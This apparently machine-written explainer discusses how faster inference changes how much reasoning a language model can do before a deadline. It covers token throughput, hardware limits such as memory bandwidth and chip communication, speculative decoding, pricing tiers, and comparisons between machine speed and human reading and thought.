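# Reasoning AI and the speed of thought: how faster inference changes how much thinking a system can do

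## What does it mean for an AI system to think faster?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text in small pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark (SiliconANGLE, *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model*, 2025), and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. The leading models now write out a good deal of working before they answer. The companies that sell them call this working "thinking" or "reasoning", whether or not it resembles human thought. The working is also made of tokens, and each token takes time to produce, so a deadline limits how many a system can produce.

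### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

To produce one token, the computer feeds the text so far into the model and gets back a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this use of a trained model "inference". Token 500 depends on tokens 1 to 499, so the computer has to produce those first, and a single answer takes time even in a data centre full of idle chips.

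The amount of calculation behind each token is roughly fixed, so a model can do more calculation on a problem by writing out intermediate steps. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, then add the two written numbers, which is easier than producing 408 in one go. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one before it answers. In *2025*, a review of that year in language models, Willison (2025) traces the approach to OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024 and says nearly every other major laboratory has since released models that use it.

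Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six effort settings, from none to max, for the July 2026 model of that name. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that a user waits 1.9 seconds for the first token of the answer with reasoning switched off, and 46 seconds at max. At the hundred-odd tokens per second that the benchmarking firm appears to list for the model, the extra 44 seconds correspond to about 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Token counts can differ widely between adjacent settings. With Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Willison (2026) counted 5,311 output tokens at the "high" setting and 31,477 at the one above it.

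An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a request, for example to run a program or search a database. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Cerebras (2026), which makes chips for fast inference, describes a coding agent that reads the task, reasons, writes code, tests it, decides on the next step and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The loop gives the model information that reasoning alone could not supply, such as whether the code runs. It also adds time, because the model produces no tokens while it waits for a tool.

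### Output speed, more streams, fewer tokens

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 output tokens per second, up to 14 times the Standard speed. This implies a Standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. The two published figures are the seller's own maximums, but they are adequate for an illustration.

GPT-5.6 Sol used about 15,000 tokens per task at max effort in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Writing 15,000 tokens in one uninterrupted stream would take a little over four and a half minutes on Standard and 20 seconds on Ultrafast. The chain of thought is just as long in both cases, but Ultrafast has a higher output speed, the rate at which tokens appear in one stream.

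A provider could also keep the output speed the same and run fourteen streams at once. Together they produce as many tokens per second as the single fast stream and finish fourteen tasks in four and a half minutes, but each task takes as long as before. The combined rate of all the streams is called throughput. Cerebras, which has an obvious interest in saying so, notes that adding graphics chips can raise throughput without making any individual response faster. A firm processing fourteen thousand invoices will care mostly about throughput, but someone waiting for a diagnosis of a crashed server will care more about how soon it arrives.

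The wait also depends on how many tokens the task needs. If a new version of the model reaches the same answer in 7,500 tokens, the wait halves on the same hardware. Sometimes the saving is slight. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.6 Sol used 15,000 tokens per task, against 16,000 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The difference between rival models can be larger. OpenAI claims that on a coding index Sol used less than half the output tokens of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and took less than half the time. The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues that current chains of thought are very wasteful and that developers could shorten them a lot by cutting unnecessary branches, using terser phrasing, or giving the model a larger vocabulary so that each token covers more text. A larger vocabulary would make tokens per second a less reliable measure of speed, because a model whose tokens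 cover more text can deliver the same text sooner while producing fewer tokens per second.

Advertised multiples need the same care. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, a post on NVIDIA's own blog, Harris (2026) reports that the Ultrafast mode of OpenAI's newer flagship generates tokens up to 8 times as fast as its Standard mode. Without the Standard speed, readers can't tell from this multiple whether Astra's fast mode is quicker or slower than the one OpenAI announced in August.

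### Bostrom's three forms

Before reasoning models existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways an intellect could surpass the human one in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is made up of a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, illustrates the three with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

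Bostrom's example of pure speed, reprinted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a computer emulation of a human brain. At ten thousand times biological speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend drops a teacup, the emulation sees it take hours to reach the carpet, because only the mind has sped up. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) argues that a speed-up would have no net effect without an external clock, so speed matters only relative to a world that does not speed up too. In such a world, Hutter argues, a faster agent makes more intelligent decisions because it can reason for longer before it has to act. He accepts that this benefit can reach a limit, such as when a chess player already plays perfectly and more calculation can only produce the moves sooner.

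Making one mind faster has different effects from adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5* compares one person at ten times normal speed with ten ordinary people, all trying to find a fact on the internet. The fast person finds it in a tenth of the time, while the ten people find it only somewhat sooner than one would, depending on how much their searches differ. A collective also needs a task it can split up, spends effort on communication, and cannot finish any single piece of work as quickly as the comparable fast mind. The post infers that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable collective can, at least as well, but notes the objection that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches. It replies that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. This reply may not hold for a language model, because whatever a stream has already written influences what it writes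 next, while a separate stream starts without that influence.

Quality is the hardest of the three to define. Before Bostrom's book appeared, Shanahan (2012) had already tried to distinguish it by reserving the label "AI+" for a mind that nobody could obtain simply by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose capping the number of operations an AI can perform per second, but concede that a system under such a cap might still be qualitatively superintelligent. Still, speed and numbers might together improve quality. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests running ten fast copies of a small model and using another to pick the best result, which its author expects to match a model ten times bigger and slower, though no measurement supports this conjecture.

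More recent writing tends to use the dimensions together. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list faster internal processing among the advantages of digital minds in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They say more computing power can provide it through "depth" (more sequential computation) or "breadth" (more parallel computation). They list the ability to copy a system exactly, including its memories, as a separate advantage. They informally set the bar for superintelligence at outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and doing so perhaps ten times sooner.

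Today's Ultrafast tier does not make GPT-5.6 Sol a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because his definition requires a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, and a higher output speed gives a model no new abilities. His distinctions between speed, collective and quality superintelligence are still useful on a smaller scale. Output speed corresponds to the first, the number of streams to the second, and how good each reasoning step is to the third. A model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because it answers sooner but the gain comes from better or less wasteful steps.

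### Counting the tokens before a deadline

For any stretch of work, a simple product gives the amount of text a system can generate:

tokens produced = output speed × wall-clock time × number of streams

Wall-clock time is the real time between the start and end of a task. In one hour, a single stream of GPT-5.6 Sol running at about 54 tokens per second writes about 193,000 tokens, or about 145,000 English words. At 750 tokens per second, it writes 2.7 million tokens, or about two million words. Cerebras states that the fast service uses the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard one. If that is right, the faster service changes only how much thinking the model can do before a deadline.

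Since OpenAI's August announcement, Artificial Analysis has listed what appear to be standard speeds of 104 to 122 tokens per second for the model, about double what the announcement implies. At those speeds, the model would generate roughly 374,000 to 439,000 tokens in an hour, and the fast tier would be six or seven times as fast as the standard one, rather than fourteen times.

The product also treats very different arrangements as equal. On the August figures, each of these yields 2.7 million tokens:

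| Arrangement | Wall-clock time | Longest sequence of dependent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One stream at 750 tokens per second | 1 hour | 2.7 million |
| Fourteen streams at about 54 | 1 hour | 193,000 |
| One stream at about 54 | 14 hours | 2.7 million |

Fourteen parallel streams cannot build on one another's results unless a further step passes those results between them. The long sequences in the table are also idealised, because OpenAI limits a single response from GPT-5.6 Sol to 128,000 output tokens. The fast service would reach that limit in under three minutes and the standard one in about forty. An hour of fast thinking would therefore require an agent working over at least 22 responses. The model can also take in at most 1.05 million tokens at a time. A stream producing 750 tokens per second writes that many in 23 minutes, after which the software has to drop or condense some of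 the earlier reasoning before continuing.

People who give a system an hour want effective thought, the useful reasoning it completes before the deadline. This is always less than the token count. An agent spends part of the hour waiting for tests to run or websites to load. Copies of the same model may all pursue the same wrong approach, and a single long chain can check one step five times. A mistake early in a chain can also spoil thousands of tokens that build on it. No instrument measures effective thought directly, and deciding which reasoning is useful requires a judgement about the task.

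The product holds by the definition of its terms, so it doesn't predict the quality of the answer, which more tokens may improve a great deal or hardly at all. Raising one term can also lower another, as when an operator adds streams to a busy machine and each one slows down. Tokens also aren't equivalent across models. A large model does more calculation for each token than a small one, and a problem that is beyond a model may stay unsolved however many tokens it writes.

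A thinking budget, the limit on what a system may use for one problem, can be set in tokens, money or time. A higher output speed lets a single stream do more thinking only when time is the limit. With a cap of 100,000 tokens, the fast service finishes in a little over two minutes and the standard one in about 31, but the chain of thought is the same length in both.

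## How fast can a model generate reasoning, and what limits it?

OpenAI's August figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol generates 54 tokens per second at Standard speed, or one token about every 18 milliseconds. A modern chip can do trillions of operations in that time. The chips probably spend most of it moving numbers around rather than calculating with them.

### Reading the weights

A large model's weights are stored in separate memory next to the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, because they don't fit inside it. For each new token, the chip must read every weight that the token uses from this memory. It has no room to keep them, so it must read them all again for the next token.

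Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many internal blocks. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters (another word for weights) but uses 32 billion of them for each token.

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, on a chip that reads 8 terabytes per second:

100 billion parameters × 1 byte = 100 gigabytes

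100 gigabytes ÷ 8 terabytes per second = 12.5 milliseconds per token

1 second ÷ 12.5 milliseconds = 80 tokens per second

A memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second is realistic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists 576 terabytes per second for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, or 8 per chip. The arithmetic takes much less time than reading the parameters from memory. Each of the 100 billion active parameters needs one multiplication and one addition, or 200 billion operations per token. Even Nvidia's older H100 chip could do that in a tenth of a millisecond under ideal conditions.

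Eight chips can each hold an eighth of the weights and read their shares at the same time, which would ideally take 1.6 milliseconds per token and give 640 tokens per second. But the chips also have to exchange partial results many times during each token, and they don't read at full speed. Epoch AI fitted a simple model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia hardware and estimated that the chips achieved about 30% of their stated memory bandwidth and lost a further 5 milliseconds per token to fixed delays. Applying both corrections, the eight chips need about 10 milliseconds per token and produce roughly 98 tokens per second. This figure is rough because the corrections come from a different model and setup, but it is much closer than 640 to the speeds providers sell.

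### Erdil's model of speed and cost

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out how fast a provider can serve a given model and what the speed costs. The companion article, Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, divides the time for one forward pass (one run of the text through the model, which normally yields one token) into four parts:

- arithmetic, the time the chips spend multiplying and adding;
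- memory, the time they take to read the weights and the stored context;
- network bandwidth, the time they take to send each other data, which grows with the amount of data;
- latency, the fixed time it takes to start an operation or an exchange between chips, even if they exchange only one byte.

Chips can read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so only the slower of the two counts. For a single chip and a short text, the model reduces to:

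time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ operations per second)

The number of users appears only in the second term. Once the chip has read a weight, it can use that weight to compute the next token for every user in the batch, the group of requests it handles together. With the H100's published specifications, the two terms are equal at about 300 users. Up to that point, an extra user doesn't slow anyone down, and the cost per token falls because more users share each read. Beyond it, everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling.

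Adding users to a batch slows each stream even below 300 users, because each user also has a KV cache, the model's stored record of the text so far. The chips have to read this cache for every token, and users with different texts can't share it. The data that chips send each other also grows with the batch. A larger batch still lowers the cost per token.

Epoch AI's idealised figures for Kimi K2.6 on one GB200 rack show how serving more users at once raises total throughput but slows output for each user. With 100 users, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, every user would get about 1,090 tokens per second and the rack would produce about 109,000. With 869 users, each would get about 770 and the rack would produce about 667,000. Each user's speed falls by less than a third, while total throughput rises about sixfold. Doubling the batch from there would halve each user's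 speed without increasing throughput. Real racks are much slower, but the tradeoff follows the same pattern.

Long chains of thought make it worse, because the cache grows with every token the model writes. On the same assumptions, one user's cache for Kimi K2.6 takes up about 4 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, so with about 120 such users the rack spends as long reading caches as reading weights.

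Erdil searches over the number of chips and the batch size to find the Pareto frontier, the set of setups that no other setup beats on both speed and cost. At the fast end of this frontier, cost rises steeply with speed. For DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, on H100s rented at $2 an hour, one economical setup gives 116 tokens per second at $1.10 per million tokens. The highest speed he finds is 215 tokens per second, on 14 chips that serve a single user. Those chips cost $28 an hour and would produce about 774,000 tokens in that time. That comes to $36 per million tokens, about 33 times the price of the economical setup for less than twice the speed.

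Communication between chips limits how much speed a provider can gain by adding more of them. The chips have to exchange results about four times in every layer of the model, one exchange after another, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. If this latency didn't matter, a provider could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the cost per token. The table applies a simplified version of Erdil's equations to Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, at two bytes per parameter on H100s.

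| Chips | Reading the weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 90 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 160 |

Past 26 chips, adding more makes the language model slower. The simplified equations assume that results travel around a ring of chips. Erdil's full model includes better arrangements for large groups of chips, but it still gives a maximum speed for every language model he tests.

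Two rules of thumb follow for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes the model only about 26% faster, because faster memory doesn't shorten the time chips spend exchanging data. The first rule fits older measurements surprisingly well. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest model, the rule predicts about 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger ones.

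The second rule helps explain why new graphics chips haven't increased output speed dramatically. Erdil estimates that the top speed for Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. At a fixed cost per token, speed increased by about 25% with each generation.

### Getting more tokens from each pass

Providers can avoid part of the wait if one reading of the weights yields several tokens. A model can't normally write token 501 before token 500, but it can check several proposed tokens in one pass, because the text it has to check already exists. Speculative decoding, which Erdil credits to Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), takes advantage of this:

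1. A small, fast "draft" model writes the next few tokens, say four, and the software records the probability q that the draft model gave to each.
2. The large model processes all four in a single pass and computes its own probability p for each.
3. The software goes through them in order and accepts each with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is at least as large as q.
4. At the first rejection, it throws away that token and everything after it, and draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model rated as more likely than the draft model did.
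5. If it has accepted all four, it can take a fifth token from the same pass of the large model.

Suppose the draft model gives a word a probability of 60% and the large model gives it 30%. The software keeps the word half the time. The draft model proposes it twice as often as the large model would, and the rejections cancel the excess. The replacement rule makes up the shortfall for words that the draft model proposes too rarely. The output therefore has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so users lose no quality.

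How much time this saves depends on how often the draft is right. If the software accepts each token with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft is γ tokens long, then the first k tokens all survive with probability α to the power k. The large model always contributes one more token, either the replacement or the extra one at the end. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

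1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

For α = 0.8 and γ = 4, this comes to an average of 3.36 tokens per pass. The procedure Erdil lists omits the extra token in step 5, so his version of the formula has γ in place of γ+1 and gives 2.95. Each token added to the draft raises the average by less than the one before it, and with α = 0.8 the average can't exceed 5 tokens per pass, however long the draft is.

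Running the draft model also takes time. If each of its passes takes a twentieth as long as a pass of the large model, four of them add 20% to each round, and the speed-up drops from 3.36 times to 2.8 times. The acceptance rate also varies with the text. Erdil measured rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, which give 2.8 to 4.1 tokens per pass of the large model when the draft is four tokens long.

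In his full model, speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and raises the cost per million tokens only from $6.54 to $7.33. The method works because the arithmetic units running the large model are mostly idle while they wait for data from memory. In a very large batch they are already busy, so checking the drafts takes time away from other users. Epoch AI thinks most major providers already use speculative decoding or a version built into the model itself. If so, current standard speeds already include the gain.

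Diffusion language models start with a block of blank or scrambled positions and fill in or revise many of them in each pass, rather than working strictly left to right. A model that finishes 256 tokens in 32 passes averages eight tokens each time it reads the weights. But it picks each token in a pass independently of the others, so the tokens can fail to fit together, and fewer passes tend to mean more such errors. Developers also have to train a diffusion model and test its quality separately, whereas speculative decoding speeds up an existing model without changing its answers.

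### Keeping the weights on the chip

Cerebras speeds up the reading of a model's weights by keeping them in memory built into its chips. Each chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of this memory, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post on the company's blog. The weights are spread over as many wafers as the model needs, and each token passes through the layers from one wafer to the next.

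Cerebras gives the memory bandwidth of one wafer in its CS-3 system as 21.6 petabytes per second, or 2,700 times the GB200's 8 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading the 100 gigabytes of the earlier example would take about 5 microseconds. The Ultrafast service, at 750 tokens per second, takes about 1,330 microseconds per token. The size of GPT-5.6 Sol isn't public, but it would have to be far larger than the example for reading memory to take that long. The bandwidth figure is the total for the whole wafer, and a token that moves through the layers in order probably uses only part of it at a time. Communication and arithmetic also take time. So a chip with thousands of times the bandwidth produces tokens perhaps ten times as fast, as one would expect if memory was only one of several limits.

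The drawback of this design is limited memory. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need at least 23 wafers, not counting users' caches, whereas a single GB200 rack can hold 13 such models.

Er describes memory bandwidth as the main limit on fast inference on graphics chips, and the simple calculation above supports her view. Erdil disagrees for providers that use many chips at once, where he finds that communication delays between chips matter more. Both can be right, since splitting the weights over more chips reduces the time spent reading them from memory but increases the time spent communicating between chips. Wafers help with both, because far more of the communication stays on one piece of silicon.

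### Current speeds and prices

In August 2026 Cerebras (2026) also announced a successor, the CS-4, with three wafers and twice the memory bandwidth per wafer. The company claims that it generates more than 4,400 tokens per second for a single user on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model much smaller than the leading ones. It also claims to be "up to 30 times faster than GPU solutions", which implies that a graphics-chip service ran at about 147 tokens per second. The phrase "up to" suggests that this was the slowest service in the comparison.

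| Date | Model and tier | Tokens per second | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, standard | 30–35 | Epoch AI, spot checks |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, standard | 40–45 | Epoch AI, spot checks |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 50–60 | Epoch AI, spot checks |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | implied by OpenAI's multiple |
| after August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 104–122 | Artificial Analysis |
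| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, standard | about 68 | implied by Er's multiple |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, Fast | about 150 | implied by Er's multiple |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | OpenAI, the seller |
| August 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B on CS-4 | over 4,400 | Cerebras, the seller |

Every figure above 200 comes from a company that sells the service or the hardware. The two implied Claude speeds are based on independent measurements by Artificial Analysis, but Cerebras chose the comparison. Standard speeds also change with the load on the provider's machines, and Epoch AI warns that its spot checks vary a lot over time. This variation may explain some of the gap between the two Standard figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

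OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a tier between standard service and specialised chips. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the usual speed, with less slowdown at busy times. Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast?*, a software company's guide, reports that Fast mode doubles the standard price of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and that Anthropic charged the same multiple for the same speed-up on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic still charged double in November, when TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, or $16 and $80 in a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the output speed. A provider could run such a tier on ordinary chips by putting fewer users in each batch, which is a move along Erdil's frontier.

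The premium for faster generation is small for a person who is waiting. A task with 15,000 output tokens on GPT-5.6 Sol costs 45 cents on Standard and 90 cents on Fast. If Standard runs at 54 tokens per second and Fast at the full 2.5 times that speed, the customer pays an extra 45 cents to save 167 seconds of generation, or about $10 per hour saved. At the higher standard speed that Artificial Analysis lists, the price per hour saved roughly doubles. The time saved doesn't matter for an agent that runs overnight, and when a task includes steps besides generation, the whole task speeds up by less than generation does.

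Ultrafast had no public price when OpenAI opened it to selected customers in August. By November the name covered newer models. According to *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site the-geek.ru, OpenAI says Ultrafast generates tokens up to 4.5 times as fast as the standard mode and uses up a subscriber's allowance more quickly. Subscribers at $200 a month can use it with GPT-6.2 Sol, and those at $500 a month can also use it with the larger GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's advertised multiple for Ultrafast has dropped from 14 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8 for GPT-6 Astra and 4.5 for the GPT-6.2 models. Without the standard speeds, we can't tell whether Ultrafast itself has become slower.

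### How much room is left

The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues that all of these speeds are far from any physical limit. It starts from a demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Cerebras hardware wrote a program in 1,500 milliseconds, at about 1,500 tokens per second. Its author would not be surprised if engineers could get the same task done in about 10 milliseconds, 150 times faster.

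Proposals to speed up reasoning involve changes to programming languages, models and hardware. Designers could create a programming language that needs far fewer tokens. Developers could shrink the model, merge several layers into one wider layer, or let the model stop computing early on easy tokens. They could also train it to do its intermediate reasoning in internal vectors, which people can't read, instead of in text. Chip makers could run the hardware at higher clock speeds with heavier cooling, build one model's weights permanently into the circuits, or switch to optical components.

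Erdil's analysis supports some of this. In his equations, the minimum time per token grows in direct proportion to the number of layers but more slowly with their width, so merging layers should help. Storing each weight in half as many bits should raise the top speed by about 26%, for the same reason that doubling bandwidth does. But most of the gains on the essay's list haven't been measured. Some would reduce accuracy, and they overlap, because a model that engineers have already shrunk has less left to remove. At 25% per generation, ordinary progress in graphics chips would take more than twenty generations to provide a factor of 150. The essay makes a good case that nothing in physics prevents a much faster model, but its 10-millisecond figure is a guess, and its author doubts that anyone would need programs that quickly.

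The supply of chips is a nearer constraint. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had served Kimi K2.6. The estimate ranges from 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 input tokens to 500 million for requests with 128,000, which are closer to long coding-agent sessions. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the total for all chips would be higher. The estimate also assumes that providers run large batches and guarantee each user only 35 tokens per second. At that speed, the chips could serve between 14 million and 570 million streams at once.

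Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow by a factor of about 3.4 each year. Demand is harder to measure because only the companies know the sizes of the models behind the published token counts. Using proxies, Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second in 2026, growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continue, demand will exceed capacity first for long requests, where the upper estimate of demand is already eight times capacity.

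Faster streams add to the shortage. To give each customer more speed on graphics chips, a provider has to shrink its batches, so the same machines produce fewer tokens in total. Specialised chips avoid some of this loss, and Cerebras claims that the CS-4 has up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, but these chips must first be manufactured and installed. Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models, which keep improving. Anthropic has already cut usage quotas at peak hours, and in August OpenAI made wider access to Ultrafast depend on growth in its capacity.

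## How does machine speed compare with human thought?

Even at its standard speed, GPT-5.6 Sol writes about ten times as fast as an average adult reads. It is harder to say whether it also thinks ten times as fast. People have compared machines with humans by component speed, words per minute and time to finish the same task. The results range from slower than a person to ten thousand times faster.

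### Transistors and neurons

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare components in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A transistor can switch on and off billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times per second. To be generous to the brain, they suppose that the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row. At a billion operations per second, this gives:

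1 billion operations per second ÷ 1,000 operations per spike = 1 million spikes per second

1 million ÷ 100 = 10,000 times as fast as a neuron

Only operations that must happen one after another count here. Imitating a neuron might take a huge number of transistors, but transistors that work side by side don't add time. The calculation covers only the signal a neuron sends and leaves out the processing that determines whether it fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that processing needed well over a thousand sequential steps.

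Erdil (2024) had already called comparisons of this kind misleading in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A graphics chip's clock ticks about once per nanosecond, but the chip finishes nothing useful in that time. On Nvidia's A100, any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100. A typical language model has around 100 layers with at least two of these multiplications in each, and each multiplication has to wait for the one before it:

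200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

The figure of 50 tokens per second is out of date, since OpenAI now advertises 750. But even at that speed, a chip with a one-gigahertz clock ticks about 1.3 million times per token, so clock speed is still a poor measure of how fast the model reasons.

Erdil prefers to compare the total amount of computation. He estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as one H100 chip, though the brain uses 20 watts and the chip uses 700. By his estimate, a leading language model of early 2024 needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, so computing power equal to the brain's could run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that these models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they could do much more in parallel.

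His measure has problems too. One reply to the post pointed out that operations per second measure the output a chip delivers to its user, but a brain's internal activity. Some other process might reach the same conclusions as a brain with far fewer operations. A pocket calculator performs far fewer than 10¹⁵ operations per second, yet it multiplies faster than any person.

Another commenter argued that engineers could build a separate circuit for every connection in a model and run the model perhaps a million times as fast as the brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. A critic answered that a single chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits would be so large that the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300 kilohertz. The commenter proposed spreading the circuits over about 10,000 chips connected by optical links, but conceded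 that slower hardware shared among many users would earn more money.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe what physics permits, and Erdil's timings for existing chips don't refute them. But nobody has built a machine that reasons at transistor speed. Real systems spend much of their time moving data, which the component comparison leaves out. The factor of 10,000 also depends on a guess about how many steps a spike requires. That factor gives a rough idea of how much room future designs might have to get faster, but it doesn't measure how fast any present system thinks.

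### Words per minute

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most people between 175 and 300. Psychologists had long quoted 300 as the normal rate. Part of the limit comes from the eyes, which stop about four times per second and take in seven or eight letters clearly at each stop. That allows roughly 280 words per minute. Above 1,000 words per minute, readers lose much of the meaning.

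Listening does not avoid this limit. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study of reading and listening rates, cites experiments in which people still understood accelerated speech well at up to 275 words per minute. Ordinary speech is slower, and audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words per minute.

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023), a forecast of future language models, uses Korba's estimate of 380 words per minute for silent verbal thought. People tend to think in fragments, however, and Korba put the rate at about 4,200 words per minute when the fragments are expanded into full sentences.

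The table compares these rates with the two speeds for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's August announcement, with each token counted as three quarters of a word. The typing rate is a rough guess from the discussion of Erdil's post.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Model at 54 tokens per second | Model at 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing quickly | about 60 | 40 times as fast | 560 times |
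| Reading aloud | 183 | 13 times | 180 times |
| Reading non-fiction silently | 238 | 10 times | 140 times |
| Verbal thought, in fragments | 380 | 6 times | 90 times |
| Verbal thought, as full sentences | 4,200 | 0.6 times | 8 times |

At 750 tokens per second, a single stream writes two million words in an hour. Someone reading 238 words per minute would need some 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks, to read them. A reader at the fast end of the usual range would need about 110 hours, and one at the slow end more than 190. These times are for reading ordinary prose once. Checking a proof or a program line by line would presumably take much longer.

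Some researchers count bits instead of words. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, cites a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing, moving and remembering. They count only choices that change the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses, and ignore slight differences in how the key is pressed. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay on faster AI systems, points out that 10 bits per second is one token per second for a model with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. By that conversion, GPT-5.6 Sol at its fastest would be 750 times as fast as a person.

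That conversion assumes that every token is equally likely, but many words in real text are easy to guess from the ones before. The result also depends on whether one counts sounds or words. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second when counting sounds, but about 13 when counting words.

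Zheng and Meister's rule can make the model look slower than a person. Suppose it writes 15,000 tokens of reasoning in 20 seconds and then picks one of four answers. The choice carries two bits, so the model produces a tenth of a bit per second. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes before moving has an even lower rate. Neither rate measures how much thinking went into the choice.

The amount of text is a poor measure of thought. People do much of their thinking without words, and a language model does a lot of calculation to produce each token. GPT-4, for example, wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5 but could solve harder problems. Models also vary in how wordy they are, so six times as much text may not contain six times as much useful reasoning.

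### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In April 2023, Steinhardt timed OpenAI's models by having them count upwards. GPT-4 wrote about 370 words per minute, almost exactly his figure for human thought, and GPT-3.5 wrote about 1,200. That June, his median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a one-in-four chance of less than half human speed and a one-in-four chance of more than 20 times human speed.

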